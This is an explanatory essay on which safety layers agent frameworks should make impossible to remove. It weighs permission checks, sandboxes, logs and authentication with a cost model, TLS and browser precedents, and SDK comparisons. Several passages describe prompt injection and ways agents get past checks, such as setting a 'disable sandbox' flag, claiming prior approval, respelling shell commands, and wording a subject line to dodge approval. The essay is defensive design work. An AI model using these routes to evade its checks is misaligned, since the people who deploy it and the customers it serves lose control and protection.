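# Which safety layers agent frameworks should make impossible for developers to remove

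## What an agent framework is, and what "impossible to remove" can mean

An agent framework, also called an agent SDK (software development kit), is a library or program that developers use to build AI agents. A language model on its own only writes text, and the framework turns that text into actions. It sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tools the reply calls for, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating these steps until the work ends. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each publish an agent framework, and many others are open source.

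Every action an agent takes passes through the framework, so its maintainers (the people who write and release it) can build in safety layers, which are components that limit, check or record what the agent does. The maintainers also decide how easily anyone can remove these layers. For example, changing a single setting may let an agent pay refunds without a person's approval.

Much recent writing calls the same machinery a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the source code of eleven agent programs, says that a developer imports a framework to build an agent but works inside a harness. It adds that this distinction is fading, because harness makers now offer their products as importable SDKs and framework vendors ship harnesses. The distinction matters little when deciding which safety layers to make impossible to remove, because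 in both cases a maintainer writes the code that runs between the model's reply and the action.

The running example is an open-source Python agent framework maintained by a small team. An online shop uses it to build a customer-support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds, and run shell commands. The shop's developer added the shell tool so that the agent could search delivery logs. A wrong lookup may expose a customer's address, a wrong refund costs money, and a shell command can do almost anything the account running it can do. The maintainers have never met this developer and must choose settings that suit everyone who installs the package.

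### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The framework sends the model this message, together with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. Then the loop begins:

1. The model proposes a tool call, which consists of the name of the lookup tool and an order number.
2. The framework checks the call and allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
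3. If the call may go ahead, the framework runs the tool, here a query to the shop's order database.
4. It records the call, the decision and the outcome.
5. It returns the result to the model, which may now propose another call, such as a refund of $40.

The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a sample task of fixing failing tests takes three rounds of tool calls (run the tests, read two files, edit one of them and test again) before the model answers in plain text. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same cycle, but one agent can also hand the conversation to another. When an approval is needed, OpenAI's framework pauses to wait for a person, then resumes the same run from where it stopped.

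Refusing a tool call does not end the run either. In Anthropic's SDK, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a check also has to block the other routes the model may try to the same action.

The loop works without step 2 or step 4, so safety layers are present only if somebody decides to add them. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program among the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied, implements the whole cycle in about 100 lines. Its only protections are limits on steps, cost, running time and badly formatted replies, plus a confirmation mode that the user has to switch on.

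### Prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol

The result returned to the model in step 5 often contains text that strangers wrote. When that text makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions, it is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In the shop, a delivery note could contain a similar line telling the agent to issue a refund.

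David C attributes the flaw to models having no separate channels for instructions and data. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the flaw may never have a complete fix. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) supports him with results from a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who sends a shop 200 emails can expect about one to succeed.

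The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The host, which is the application that contains the model, connects to a server and calls the tools it offers. Anthropic created MCP and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The maintainers reported with the July release of Model Context Protocol (2026) that its main SDKs get close to half a billion downloads a month.

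Dividing responsibility for user consent is awkward for a framework's maintainers. The Model Context Protocol specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any of them, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this. If the shop's developer connects an MCP server for parcel tracking, either the framework or the developer's own code has to ask the user for consent.

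### Where the four layers sit

The permission check is step 2. It treats the model's output as "a request, not a decision" (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*). For the support agent, it might allow all lookups, allow refunds up to $50 and ask an employee about anything larger. The check is limited because it works only on what the tool call contains. UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, give the example of a rule that forbids reading a user's login keys. The rule stops the agent's file-reading tool but not a shell command that prints the same file.

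The sandbox, which surrounds step 3, is meant to close that gap. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced outside the model, that limits which files, processes and networks a running command can reach. In UT Austin's slides, the sandbox determines what the agent can touch, and the permission check determines when it must ask. Neither can replace the other. Joshi points out that a sandbox around commands has no effect on tools that run inside the framework's own process. The shop's refund function is probably such a tool. Even a perfect sandbox would let a fraudulent refund through, because the function is supposed to pay refunds.

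The log, step 4, records a trace, which is the sequence of model calls, tool calls and decisions in one run. It does not stop anything by itself. David C recommends recording failed tool calls as well as successful ones, since an attacker will usually need several tries to succeed and the failures may give early warning. Logs also create a privacy risk, because a support agent's trace contains customers' names and complaints.

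Authentication establishes who is commanding the agent. It happens before step 1, and again whenever someone answers an approval request or changes a setting. Joshi's design marks messages that a person types, but not text from a web page, a schedule or another agent. The shop needs at least three identities: the customer who chats, the employee who approves large refunds and the developer who changes the configuration. If the framework cannot tell them apart, a customer can approve a refund by writing that the manager has agreed. Authentication can also mean proving the agent's identity to outside services such as a payment company. Microsoft's security guidance for its Agent Framework leaves that task to client libraries the developer chooses.

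### Who might remove a layer

The maintainers can drop a layer in a new release. Barbaste and colleagues found that the OpenHands project dropped a security analyser called Invariant when it rebuilt its SDK, though it replaced it with several others. The developer can leave a layer off or pass an option that disables it. An administrator, who sets policy for an organisation's machines and accounts, can relax a rule for every developer at once.

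End users tend to remove layers in small pieces. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) explains that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. Each grant removes one question from the permission check. At the shop, an employee tired of approving $60 refunds would grant lasting permission for them.

The fifth party is the model. It has no authority of its own, but it can write files and run commands, and a framework's settings are often files. Joshi's examples of what goes wrong include a model setting a "disable sandbox" flag on its own tool call, a model describing a command as already approved, and a scheduled prompt running a settings command that adds a permission. His rule is to keep saved permissions in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. A less obvious problem is a check that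 depends on the model's judgement. One OpenHands analyser uses the model's risk rating of its own action, so a misled model can supply a low rating. The project can combine this analyser with rule-based ones and act on the worst verdict.

An attacker has to work through one of these five. For example, prompt injection works through the model, and a shared project file that loosens a setting works through the developer who opens the project.

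### The ladder of removability

Between a protection that nobody has switched on and one that nobody in the building can switch off lie several degrees.

| Rung | What removes the layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Nothing: it is absent until a developer adds it | Approval of tool calls in Agent Framework, which by default runs every tool without asking (Microsoft) |
| On by default | An ordinary setting | Tracing in the normal server-side use of OpenAI's Agents SDK (OpenAI's *Quickstart*) |
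| Override that needs an explicit act | A setting whose name or procedure makes the risk plain | The "danger-full-access" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lifts its sandbox (UT Austin) |
| Administrator lock | A decision by the organisation | The list of outside services to which a company's Claude users may connect (Anthropic) |
| Hard requirement | A change to the source code | A short list of destructive commands that the agent Hermes refuses in every mode (Barbaste and colleagues) |
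| External enforcement | A decision by whoever runs the outside system | A gateway that reads the tool's name in an MCP request and blocks the call (Model Context Protocol) |

A layer can be easier to remove for one party than for another. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a "yolo" mode that skips approval questions, which a user may choose at launch. Hermes reads the setting only at startup, so injected text cannot lead the model to switch the mode on partway through a run. The approval questions are therefore a default that the user can override but the model cannot. Twelve patterns, including commands that erase or reformat a disk, remain blocked for both when Hermes runs commands directly on the user's machine. Hermes skips its dangerous-command checks when commands run in a container, a sealed-off environment, unless that container can reach folders on the host. Maintainers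 should state the scope of even a hard requirement.

To count as external enforcement, the top rung, a layer must have both its mechanism and its on/off switch outside the developer's control. Codex's sandbox doesn't meet this standard. The operating system enforces the sandbox, but only when Codex requests it, and one setting disables that request, so the control is still inside the program.

Some maintainers leave a safety layer out altogether. Pi, another agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, ships without a sandbox, and its maintainers argue in the documentation that a partial one inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." That is a fair warning to anyone who locks a weak layer and calls the result safe, but it is a less persuasive reason to offer nothing, since a maintainer can ship a modest protection and describe its limits.

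### Two meanings of "impossible"

Anyone can edit open-source code. The shop's developer can delete the permission check from the installed Python package, or replace the checking function with a line or two in their own program. Maintainers of an open-source framework can't prevent either change, so "impossible to remove" can only mean one of two things.

"Impossible to remove" can mean that no supported setting removes the layer. The framework has no option, environment variable or flag for it, so a developer has to change code to remove the layer and keep that change working through every upgrade. How much this is worth when anyone may fork the project is a separate question, but it does prevent removal by a copied configuration line or by a misled model that can only reach settings. The layer can still contain mistakes. Joshi checked his own program against a list of 30 items and found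 that 14 failed, including the rule that refusals come before any mode, extension or approval.

"Impossible to remove" can also mean that someone other than the developer controls the safety layer. Suppose the payment company rejects any refund above $100 unless the request carries an employee's credential, which the agent can't access. Even if the developer rewrites the entire framework, the agent's refunds above $100 will still fail. The payment company could lift the limit, so "impossible" here means impossible for the developer and the model.

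Hosting moves the control in the same way. OpenAI sells a hosted Agents API, where it runs the agent program and manages the infrastructure, while its Agents SDK leaves deployment and approvals to the developer's application. The maintainers in the example have only the second kind of product, a library that runs inside a process the shop owns, so the highest rung they can reach alone is the hard requirement. To go further, they need an operating system, a gateway or a payment company to enforce the control from outside that process.

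## How to decide whether a layer should be locked

A locked layer is one that no supported setting can remove. Few layers should be locked, because every lock also stops people who have a good reason to bypass it. The usual alternative, a layer that is on by default but can be overridden, already protects everyone who never changes the setting. A lock adds protection only where someone would otherwise have turned the layer off.

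### What a locked layer has to do

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked out what the US Air Force would need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. He worried that a user with permission to program the machine might use it to reach other people's files. To prevent this, he proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, a device or another program against what the program's user may do. It must meet three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test. Operating systems of the day failed the last condition because they had more than 100,000 instructions, and too much of that code ran with full privileges for anyone to check it all.

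A framework's permission check has the same job. Maintainers can route every tool call through one function, including calls to MCP servers and calls that resume after an approval, and they can keep that function short enough to read in one sitting. Tampering is harder to prevent, whether by the developer or by the model. The model cannot alter the function through an order lookup, but a shell command running under the same account could overwrite the installed package. A lock may therefore stop a customer but not the developer, and whether it stops the model depends on what the shell tool can write to.

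*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual survey without experiments, compares agent runtimes to operating-system kernels because both schedule work, manage permissions and isolate programs. The comparison is limited because a kernel relies on the processor to stop other programs from overwriting it, and a Python library doesn't have that protection.

Two of the eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) apply directly to locks. One is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses everything that no rule permits. The paper argues for this principle by comparing the effects of mistakes. If a shop lists the tools its agent may run without approval and somebody forgets to add the order lookup, employees get unnecessary approval requests and fix the list within a day. If the shop instead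 lists the tools that need approval and somebody forgets the refund function, refunds go out without approval and nobody notices.

Complete mediation means checking every access for authority, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of storing the result of a check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. For example, an approval that an employee gave on Monday should not let a refund through on Friday if the employee has left by then. A locked check protects much less than it appears to if some route avoids it, as the Android case below shows.

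### Five questions about each layer

Suppose the maintainers are considering a rule that a person must approve every refund or other payment before it is made, with no setting to turn the rule off. They can ask five questions about this rule or any other layer.

1. **Who bears the harm if the layer is missing?** If only the developer who switched it off suffers, an override with a clear name is enough. A false refund costs the shop money, which the shop might accept. But other companies will use the same framework to pay out of customers' accounts, and those customers never chose the setting. The more of the harm that falls on outsiders, the stronger the case for a lock.

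2. **Can the framework enforce it in every environment?** The framework itself carries out the payment call, so it can hold the call back on a laptop or a server alike. A sandbox depends on the operating system. Where the layer cannot run, a lock either stops the framework from working or lets actions through unprotected while still appearing to be on. A maintainer who can't accept the first outcome should not lock the layer.

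3. **How many legitimate uses does it break?** The payment rule would interrupt automated tests, overnight batches and $3 refunds. Browser makers draw the line by certainty. According to Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, a browser that is sure of an attack shows an error page with no way past it, and one that may be raising a false alarm shows a warning that the user can dismiss.

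4. **Can another party enforce it better?** If the payment company already enforces its own refund limit, the framework's best contribution may be to pass the employee's credential along correctly. Where no outside party sets a limit, or where only some payment companies do, the framework's own check has more to add.

5. **Will developers patch it out?** If most of the developers who dislike the lock will do so, it protects few people. Patching also leaves behind altered copies whose owners may put off upgrades, including security fixes, so that they do not have to redo the change.

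If a framework can't enforce a layer, that is almost enough reason on its own not to lock it. The answers to the other questions are matters of degree, and a maintainer can weigh them against one another with rough numbers.

### A worked cost comparison

The yearly benefit of a lock, over a default with an override, is the loss it prevents among deployments that would otherwise have left the layer off:

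Benefit = N × d × (1 − f) × p × L

The yearly cost is the trouble it causes:

Cost = N × u × c

The values below are invented. The exemption in the last column allows refunds of up to $50 without approval until the day's total reaches a fixed sum. It also covers test credentials, which move no real money.

| Term | Meaning | Full lock | Lock with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Deployments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
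| d | Share that would otherwise switch the layer off | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f | Share of those who patch it out anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p | Yearly chance of an incident that the layer prevents | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| L | Loss from one incident | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| u | Share of all deployments that the lock hinders | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| c | Yearly cost to each of those | $200 | $200 |
| | **Benefit** | **$500,000** | **$400,000** |
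| | **Cost** | **$600,000** | **$100,000** |

Without the full lock, 2,000 deployments would switch the layer off. Half of them patch it out even when it is locked, so the lock protects the other 1,000, which prevents ten incidents a year and saves $500,000. The lock also hinders 3,000 deployments, including some whose developers only wanted to turn the layer off for a test run. At $200 each, this costs $600,000, so the full lock loses $100,000. With the exemption, two of the ten incidents still happen because an attacker can steal small refunds, which reduces the savings to $400,000. But the lock now hinders only 500 deployments, at a cost of $100,000, so it has a net benefit of $300,000.

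The size of the gap between benefit and cost matters more than which is larger. The full lock would break even if p were 0.012 instead of 0.01, and nobody knows the chance of an incident that precisely. With the exemption, the lock would still break even if p were a quarter of the assumed value. Maintainers will usually gain more by looking for an exemption than by refining their estimates. A good exemption is about as limited as the use of a store's emergency exit, which *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses to illustrate fail-safe defaults. Outsiders cannot use the exit to get in, and insiders may use it only in an emergency.

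The formula is crude in two ways. It uses one value of p for everyone, although the people who switch a layer off may be running harmless test systems or be the most careless users. It also gives a dollar lost by a stranger the same weight as a dollar of inconvenience to a developer. A maintainer who thinks strangers deserve more protection can multiply strangers' losses by two or three, as long as they state the multiplier openly.

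### Evidence from certificate checks

The best-measured precedent is TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol that encrypts web connections. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and the connecting program has to check it. If the program skips the check, anyone who controls the Wi-Fi can pose as the user's bank. The check also fails for harmless reasons, such as when a test server uses a certificate that its developer signed themselves. Developers have long had ways to turn the check off.

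For *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues presented false certificates to programs other than browsers. Payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal accepted them, as did most payment modules for four online shopping carts and the Android app of Chase, a large US bank. They concluded that disabling the certificate check appeared to be "the developers' preferred solution to any problem with SSL libraries." They suspected that somebody had changed Chase's app temporarily during development and forgotten to reverse the change. The programmers of Amazon's PHP payment library had tried to turn on part of the check by setting an option to "true". The software read "true" as 1, which turned that part off, whereas the default value of 2 would have kept it on.

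In the same year, Fahl and colleagues examined 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that faulty checking code left 8% open to interception (recounted in Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020, *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*). Counts like this can be too high. The security researcher Jon Oberheide told Threatpost that an app may contain such code without ever running it, for instance when only its debug mode skips the check.

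Google responded with safer defaults and a partial lock. Android 7, released in 2016, let developers adjust certificate checks in a settings file without writing code, and Android 9, released in 2018, made apps refuse unencrypted connections unless the developer allowed them. Google also announced that its app store would block apps with unsafe certificate-checking code. Oltrogge and colleagues then examined 1,335,322 free apps and found that 88.87% of the 99,212 with custom settings had weakened the defaults.

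That percentage makes the defaults look worse than they were, since developers who are happy with the default have little reason to write a settings file. The 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later are a fairer test. Of these, 84,060 (15%) allowed unencrypted connections again in the settings file, and 174,369 (31%) allowed them through an older switch. Even if no app appears in both groups, more than half kept the default. But the share of developers who override a restriction can evidently be larger than the 0.2 in the worked example.

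Developers had little need for many of these overrides. Oltrogge and colleagues found 8,935 apps that allowed unencrypted connections to sites where encrypted ones worked. Another 1,609 contained a snippet from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising library, which told developers to allow unencrypted traffic everywhere. Developers had even copied the snippet's exception for the placeholder address example.com. The researchers also picked 20 apps that allowed unencrypted traffic and were likely to handle sensitive data. Eleven of them used unencrypted connections, and the researchers found login details in all eleven.

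Android also lets developers trust extra certificates in a section of the settings file that applies only during debugging. This narrow exemption, used by 10,085 apps, let developers test without weakening the published app. Some apps still had risky settings. Only 41 clearly had a testing tool's certificate in their live settings, but another 8,606 trusted any certificate the phone's user had installed, which most apps don't need to do.

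Developers could still override the settings file because Google had not removed the older programming interfaces for writing their own checks. Oltrogge and colleagues found vulnerable code in 5,511 of 15,000 current apps. When they submitted deliberately vulnerable apps to Google's store, it caught only the trivial cases. A 2019 study they cite, by Rahaman and colleagues, had found unsafe checking code in 25.3% of 6,181 apps. The samples and methods differ too much from those of 2012 to show a trend, but the problem persisted despite a new default, a new settings file and a store review. An agent framework would repeat the mistake if it locked its new approval system but kept an older function that runs tools directly.

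### Evidence from browsers

Browsers let users override security warnings, and how often users do so varies widely. Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. For warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, the rates in the standard releases were between 7.2% and 23.2%. So warnings can work well, but their effect depends heavily on their design and on how often they are wrong. Certificate warnings are often wrong. According to eWeek's report of a talk by Felt, attacks cause a minority of them, and other causes include badly set clocks, faulty certificates and school networks that intercept traffic.

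Warnings may deter agent developers less than they deter the public. Users of Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the standard version. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without testing it, that people on test versions have more technical skill. If they are right, a stern message beside an override will stop fewer developers than its author hopes. Employees who answer an agent's approval requests all day have a related problem, approval fatigue.

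The standard *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012) lets a website declare that browsers may reach it only over secure connections. If the certificate check then fails, the browser ends the connection and gives the visitor no way to continue. An early draft, *Strict Transport Security*, applied this to every error or warning, including those caused by a site's self-signed certificate. In the mailing-list thread *failing insecure connections and user recourse*, Yoav Nir pointed out that the draft's overview said browsers "need" to prevent click-through but then called ending the connection "acceptable". The reply pointed him to the binding text, which says that the browser "MUST" end it.

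In Akhawe and Felt's data, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Chrome came with a built-in list of sites that used HSTS or whose expected certificates were stored in the browser, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Akhawe and Felt measured how often these warnings appeared, so we don't know whether some of the blocked visitors tried another browser.

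A site can cancel HSTS by sending browsers a policy lifetime of zero over a secure connection, as UpGuard explains. The site's operator, unlike a visitor, knows whether the certificate should work. HSTS is a good model for agents because it leaves the decision to the party with the relevant knowledge, and an attacker who has only fooled the visitor cannot change it.

### Objections to locking

The most common objection to locking a layer is that a determined developer can fork an open-source framework and remove the lock, which is true. Saltzer and Schroeder describe systems with features that prevent mistakes but provide no real protection. They write that such features may ensure that a breach is probably deliberate rather than accidental, but that it would be a mistake to claim they provide security. The same is true of a lock inside a library. Preventing accidents is still valuable, as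 the copied MoPub snippet and the forgotten change in Chase's app suggest. Somebody has to decide to fork a framework, and creating and maintaining the fork takes work. The cost comparison already accounts for forks. If 90% of unwilling developers patched out the full lock instead of half, its benefit would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, which would be a reason to lock fewer layers.

More worryingly, locks may drive developers out of the framework altogether. Developers can call the model's API directly and write their own loop, but they then lose every other layer too. Georgiev and colleagues saw something similar in the shopping carts. When the usual connection library was missing, the carts typically fell back on a basic PHP function that does not check certificates. An agent loop is so short that developers can easily leave, so they will tolerate only limited trouble from a lock. Maintainers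 can best respond by finding out what developers are trying to do. Many who disabled certificate checks only wanted to connect to their own test server. Georgiev and colleagues recommend a temporary list of trusted certificates for that purpose, so the test works with the check still on. If maintainers can't find a similar exemption and the complaints continue, they should remove the lock.

Maintainers also cannot know where their library will run. Saltzer and Schroeder's own principles support this objection. Under one of them, least common mechanism, designers should minimise what all users share and depend on. They prefer a library procedure to one built into the system's core, because a dissatisfied user can replace the library procedure or do without it. This is a strong argument against locking the content of a policy, since no maintainer can say whether $50 is a sensible refund limit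 for a jeweller. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a check. The framework can require every payment to pass through a check and treat a crashed check as a refusal, while the developer decides what the check allows.

Some people object on principle that maintainers write software and have no mandate to govern the people who use it. That objection should prevail where the developer alone bears the risk. It is weaker when the harm falls on a shop's customers, who can neither see the setting nor change it. Georgiev and colleagues found many developers who had turned off certificate checks while still assuring users that the software supported SSL. Leaving the choice to the developer in such a case lets the developer decide for the customers. Lawmakers have sometimes gone further than any maintainer can, for example by banning default passwords. Maintainers can still make a lock easier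 to accept by publishing the reason for it and the evidence that would make them remove it, and an open-source licence leaves everyone free to fork the framework.

The hardest objection to answer is that a lock gives false assurance. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who focus on protections, especially those that no attack can defeat in principle, may come to trust the whole system too much. Anderson wrote that solving the procedural problems of secret data without stopping the malicious user gives only an illusion of security. More recently, Oltrogge and colleagues got unsafe apps past Google's store review, although official announcements said that it blocked them. A shop that believes nobody can remove the payment check may stop reading its refund records, and the lock could then leave it worse off than a default it knew could be removed.

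Careful wording reduces this risk but does not remove it. The maintainers can state next to each lock whom it stops and under what conditions. For the payment rule, they would write that a customer cannot get past it by asking, that the model can get past it only if it can write to the framework's files, and that a developer can remove it by editing the code. They should also say that the rule does not stop an employee from approving every refund without reading the request.

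## Permission checks on tool calls

The payment rule in the worked example is a permission check. In most frameworks, several pieces of code together determine whether a call runs. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's agent framework, evaluates a call in six steps, and their order determines whether a check the developer wrote runs.

### The six steps of the Claude Agent SDK

Suppose the shop had built its support agent with this SDK, and a forged delivery note leads the model to propose a refund of $5,000. As Anthropic documented the process in November 2026, the call goes through these steps in order:

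1. **Hooks.** A hook is a function that the developer registers to run at a fixed point. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can refuse the refund or pass it on. If it returns "allow", the next two steps still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** These name tools, or particular uses of a tool, that are off limits. A match ends the matter, whatever the hook returned and whatever mode is active.
3. **Ask rules.** A match sends the call directly to the callback in step 6, even if step 4 or 5 would have approved it.
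4. **Permission mode.** This setting covers the whole session. The default mode passes the refund on to step 5, while the bypassPermissions mode approves nearly everything that gets this far.
5. **Allow rules.** These approve in advance the tools they name. The SDK also lets some low-risk calls through here without any rule, such as reading a file in the working directory.
6. **The canUseTool callback.** The developer writes this function to decide whatever is left. It can apply a rule of its own or put the question to an employee.

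If the developer supplies no callback and nothing else approves the refund, the default mode refuses it. A stricter mode, dontAsk, skips the callback and refuses every call that would otherwise have gone to it.

### A callback that never runs

The shop's developer writes a callback that refuses refunds above $50 unless an employee has agreed, and it works in testing. Later the developer adds the refund tool to an option called allowed_tools, thinking it lists the tools the agent may use. The option instead approves the listed tools in advance, and tools missing from the list remain available. From then on, step 5 approves every refund, so the callback never runs for them. Anthropic warns that checks placed in the callback "are silently bypassed for that tool".

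| Where the $50 check sits | Other settings | What happens to the $5,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | None | The callback refuses it |
| Callback | Refund tool in allowed_tools | Step 5 approves it and the shop pays |
| Callback | bypassPermissions mode | Step 4 approves it and the shop pays |
| Callback | Refund tool in allowed_tools, plus an ask rule for it | Step 3 sends it to the callback, which refuses it |
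| PreToolUse hook | Any of the above | The hook refuses it |

The hook still works because it runs before every step that can approve a call. A developer who wants to check all refunds should put the check in the hook. The developer can also delete the hook, so it protects the shop against a misunderstood setting but not against a developer who wants to remove the check.

The TypeScript version of the SDK warns about some of these mistakes. If a program supplies a callback and also either chooses bypassPermissions or lists a bare tool name in the allowed tools, the SDK emits a warning with the code CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED. The warning appears once, when the program sets up the query, and doesn't block any call or change any option. The check doesn't cover allow rules in settings files, so a rule in the project's shared settings can approve refunds ahead of the callback without a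 warning. It also doesn't cover the mode that accepts file edits automatically, or allow rules that name only some uses of a tool.

Anthropic has a reason not to make this an error. Many developers approve harmless tools in advance and want the callback only for the rest, so the configuration may be intentional or a mistake. The SDK can't determine which it is unless the developer specifies which tools need the callback. The TypeScript SDK partly solves this with a per-tool policy called always_ask. Allow rules can't approve a custom tool with this policy, but the auto, plan and bypassPermissions modes still can. A framework could go further by blocking startup if any setting would approve such a tool before its check had run.

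### What rules can and cannot express

Anthropic applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a more specific rule gets no priority. If an organisation denies every command of the AWS cloud tool, a developer can't use a narrower allow rule to permit one harmless listing command. This is sometimes annoying, but anyone who reads a deny rule knows that no allow rule elsewhere cancels it.

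A deny or ask rule can match an argument's exact value or a text pattern, but it can't express "more than $50". The shop has to code that limit in a hook, the callback or the refund function.

Shell commands are harder still to check because there are many ways to write the same command. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Another rule might restrict the download program curl to GitHub by matching the start of the address, but a permitted address could redirect anywhere. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox where the limit has to hold. Locking a shell rule therefore guarantees only that the software will block the spellings the rule matches. A refund call is easier to check because its amount and destination arrive as separate fields.

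### OpenAI's approvals and guardrails

The OpenAI Agents SDK offers two mechanisms for checking tool calls, and developers attach each one where they think it is necessary. The SDK has no check that applies to every tool.

The first check is approval. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks an order-cancelling tool as needing approval, so the run pauses for a decision whenever an agent calls it, including a nested agent or one that has taken over the conversation. The guide's sample code, which is only meant to show the mechanics, prints the name of each pending call and immediately approves it. But developers copied MoPub's unsafe snippet word for word, and a copy of this one would approve every call without anyone reviewing it.

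OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of the human-in-the-loop guide for Python, lists the tools that accept approvals: ordinary functions, agents used as tools, the local shell and file-patching tools, and MCP servers. OpenAI's hosted shell does not accept them. For some tools, including the local shell, the developer can supply a function that answers approval requests in place of a person. The approval condition can also be a function, and one sample requires approval for an email only if its subject contains "refund". The model writes that subject, so a misled model could avoid the approval request by writing "your money back". A condition on the amount and the receiving account would be much harder to evade.

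The second mechanism is the tool guardrail, an automatic check that runs before or after a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails apply to function tools but not to hosted tools or the built-in computer, shell and patch tools. They also don't cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, because the SDK runs handoffs through separate code. OpenAI also says that the method for turning an agent into a tool doesn't directly offer a guardrail option.

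Guardrails on a whole agent leave other gaps. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a workflow, and by default they run alongside the model, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time a guardrail detects a problem. A shop that relied on an input guardrail to catch fraudulent refund requests could therefore pay the refund before the run stops.

When an agent uses hosted MCP tools, OpenAI's servers call the remote MCP server, and according to OpenAI the call does not return to the developer's Python process. Changes to the SDK's own code therefore cannot fully enforce permission checks on these calls. The developer can ask OpenAI to require approval, but one of the samples sets this option to "never". OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends connecting to a local or private MCP server when the developer's own program should control filtering or approvals.

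The MCP specification doesn't close this gap either, because the protocol cannot enforce its own requirement of user consent.

### LangChain, Microsoft and Google

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, two widely used open-source frameworks. He distinguishes between whether an agent has a refund tool at all and whether it may make a particular refund, for a given amount, to a given account. By default, both frameworks look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right types, and run it. Developers can add a component that asks a person, but the default setup doesn't include one. He found the same gap in LlamaIndex, another framework, and in the public code of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit.

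In a demonstration of the gap in permission checks, LangChain received a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and it applied the change to a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a check written by the person who ran the demonstration, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

ScopeGate checks in turn that the policy covers the tool, that the restricted arguments have permitted values, that the amount is within a limit, and that the call carries a key that prevents accidental repeats. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. In tests it let through none of 48 prepared attacks and none of 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. The tests were small, and the program's own author ran them. They also exposed a bug in an early version, which allowed a refund whose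 amount was NaN, the value computers use for "not a number". NaN never counts as greater than another number, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than $50 doesn't refuse it. The corrected rule allows an amount only if it is an ordinary number between zero and the limit.

Microsoft's Agent Framework runs tools without approval unless the developer marks them as requiring it. *人間が介入する承認を伴う関数ツールの使用*, the Japanese edition of a Microsoft tutorial, shows how to do this by setting a function's approval mode to "always_require". The run then ends with a request for a decision. According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the calling application must get the decision and pass it back in a new run.

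| Framework | Does a check exist by default? | What it covers | How a developer removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Yes. A call that needs approval fails unless something approves it | Built-in and MCP tools, except calls that the SDK considers low-risk | One mode setting, although hooks, deny rules and ask rules still apply |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Approvals cover most tools but not the hosted shell. Tool guardrails cover only function tools | Leave out the marking, or supply a function that always approves |
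| LangChain and LangGraph | Only for tool names and argument types | The calls that an added approval component handles | Leave out the component |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Functions that the developer marks | Leave out the marking |

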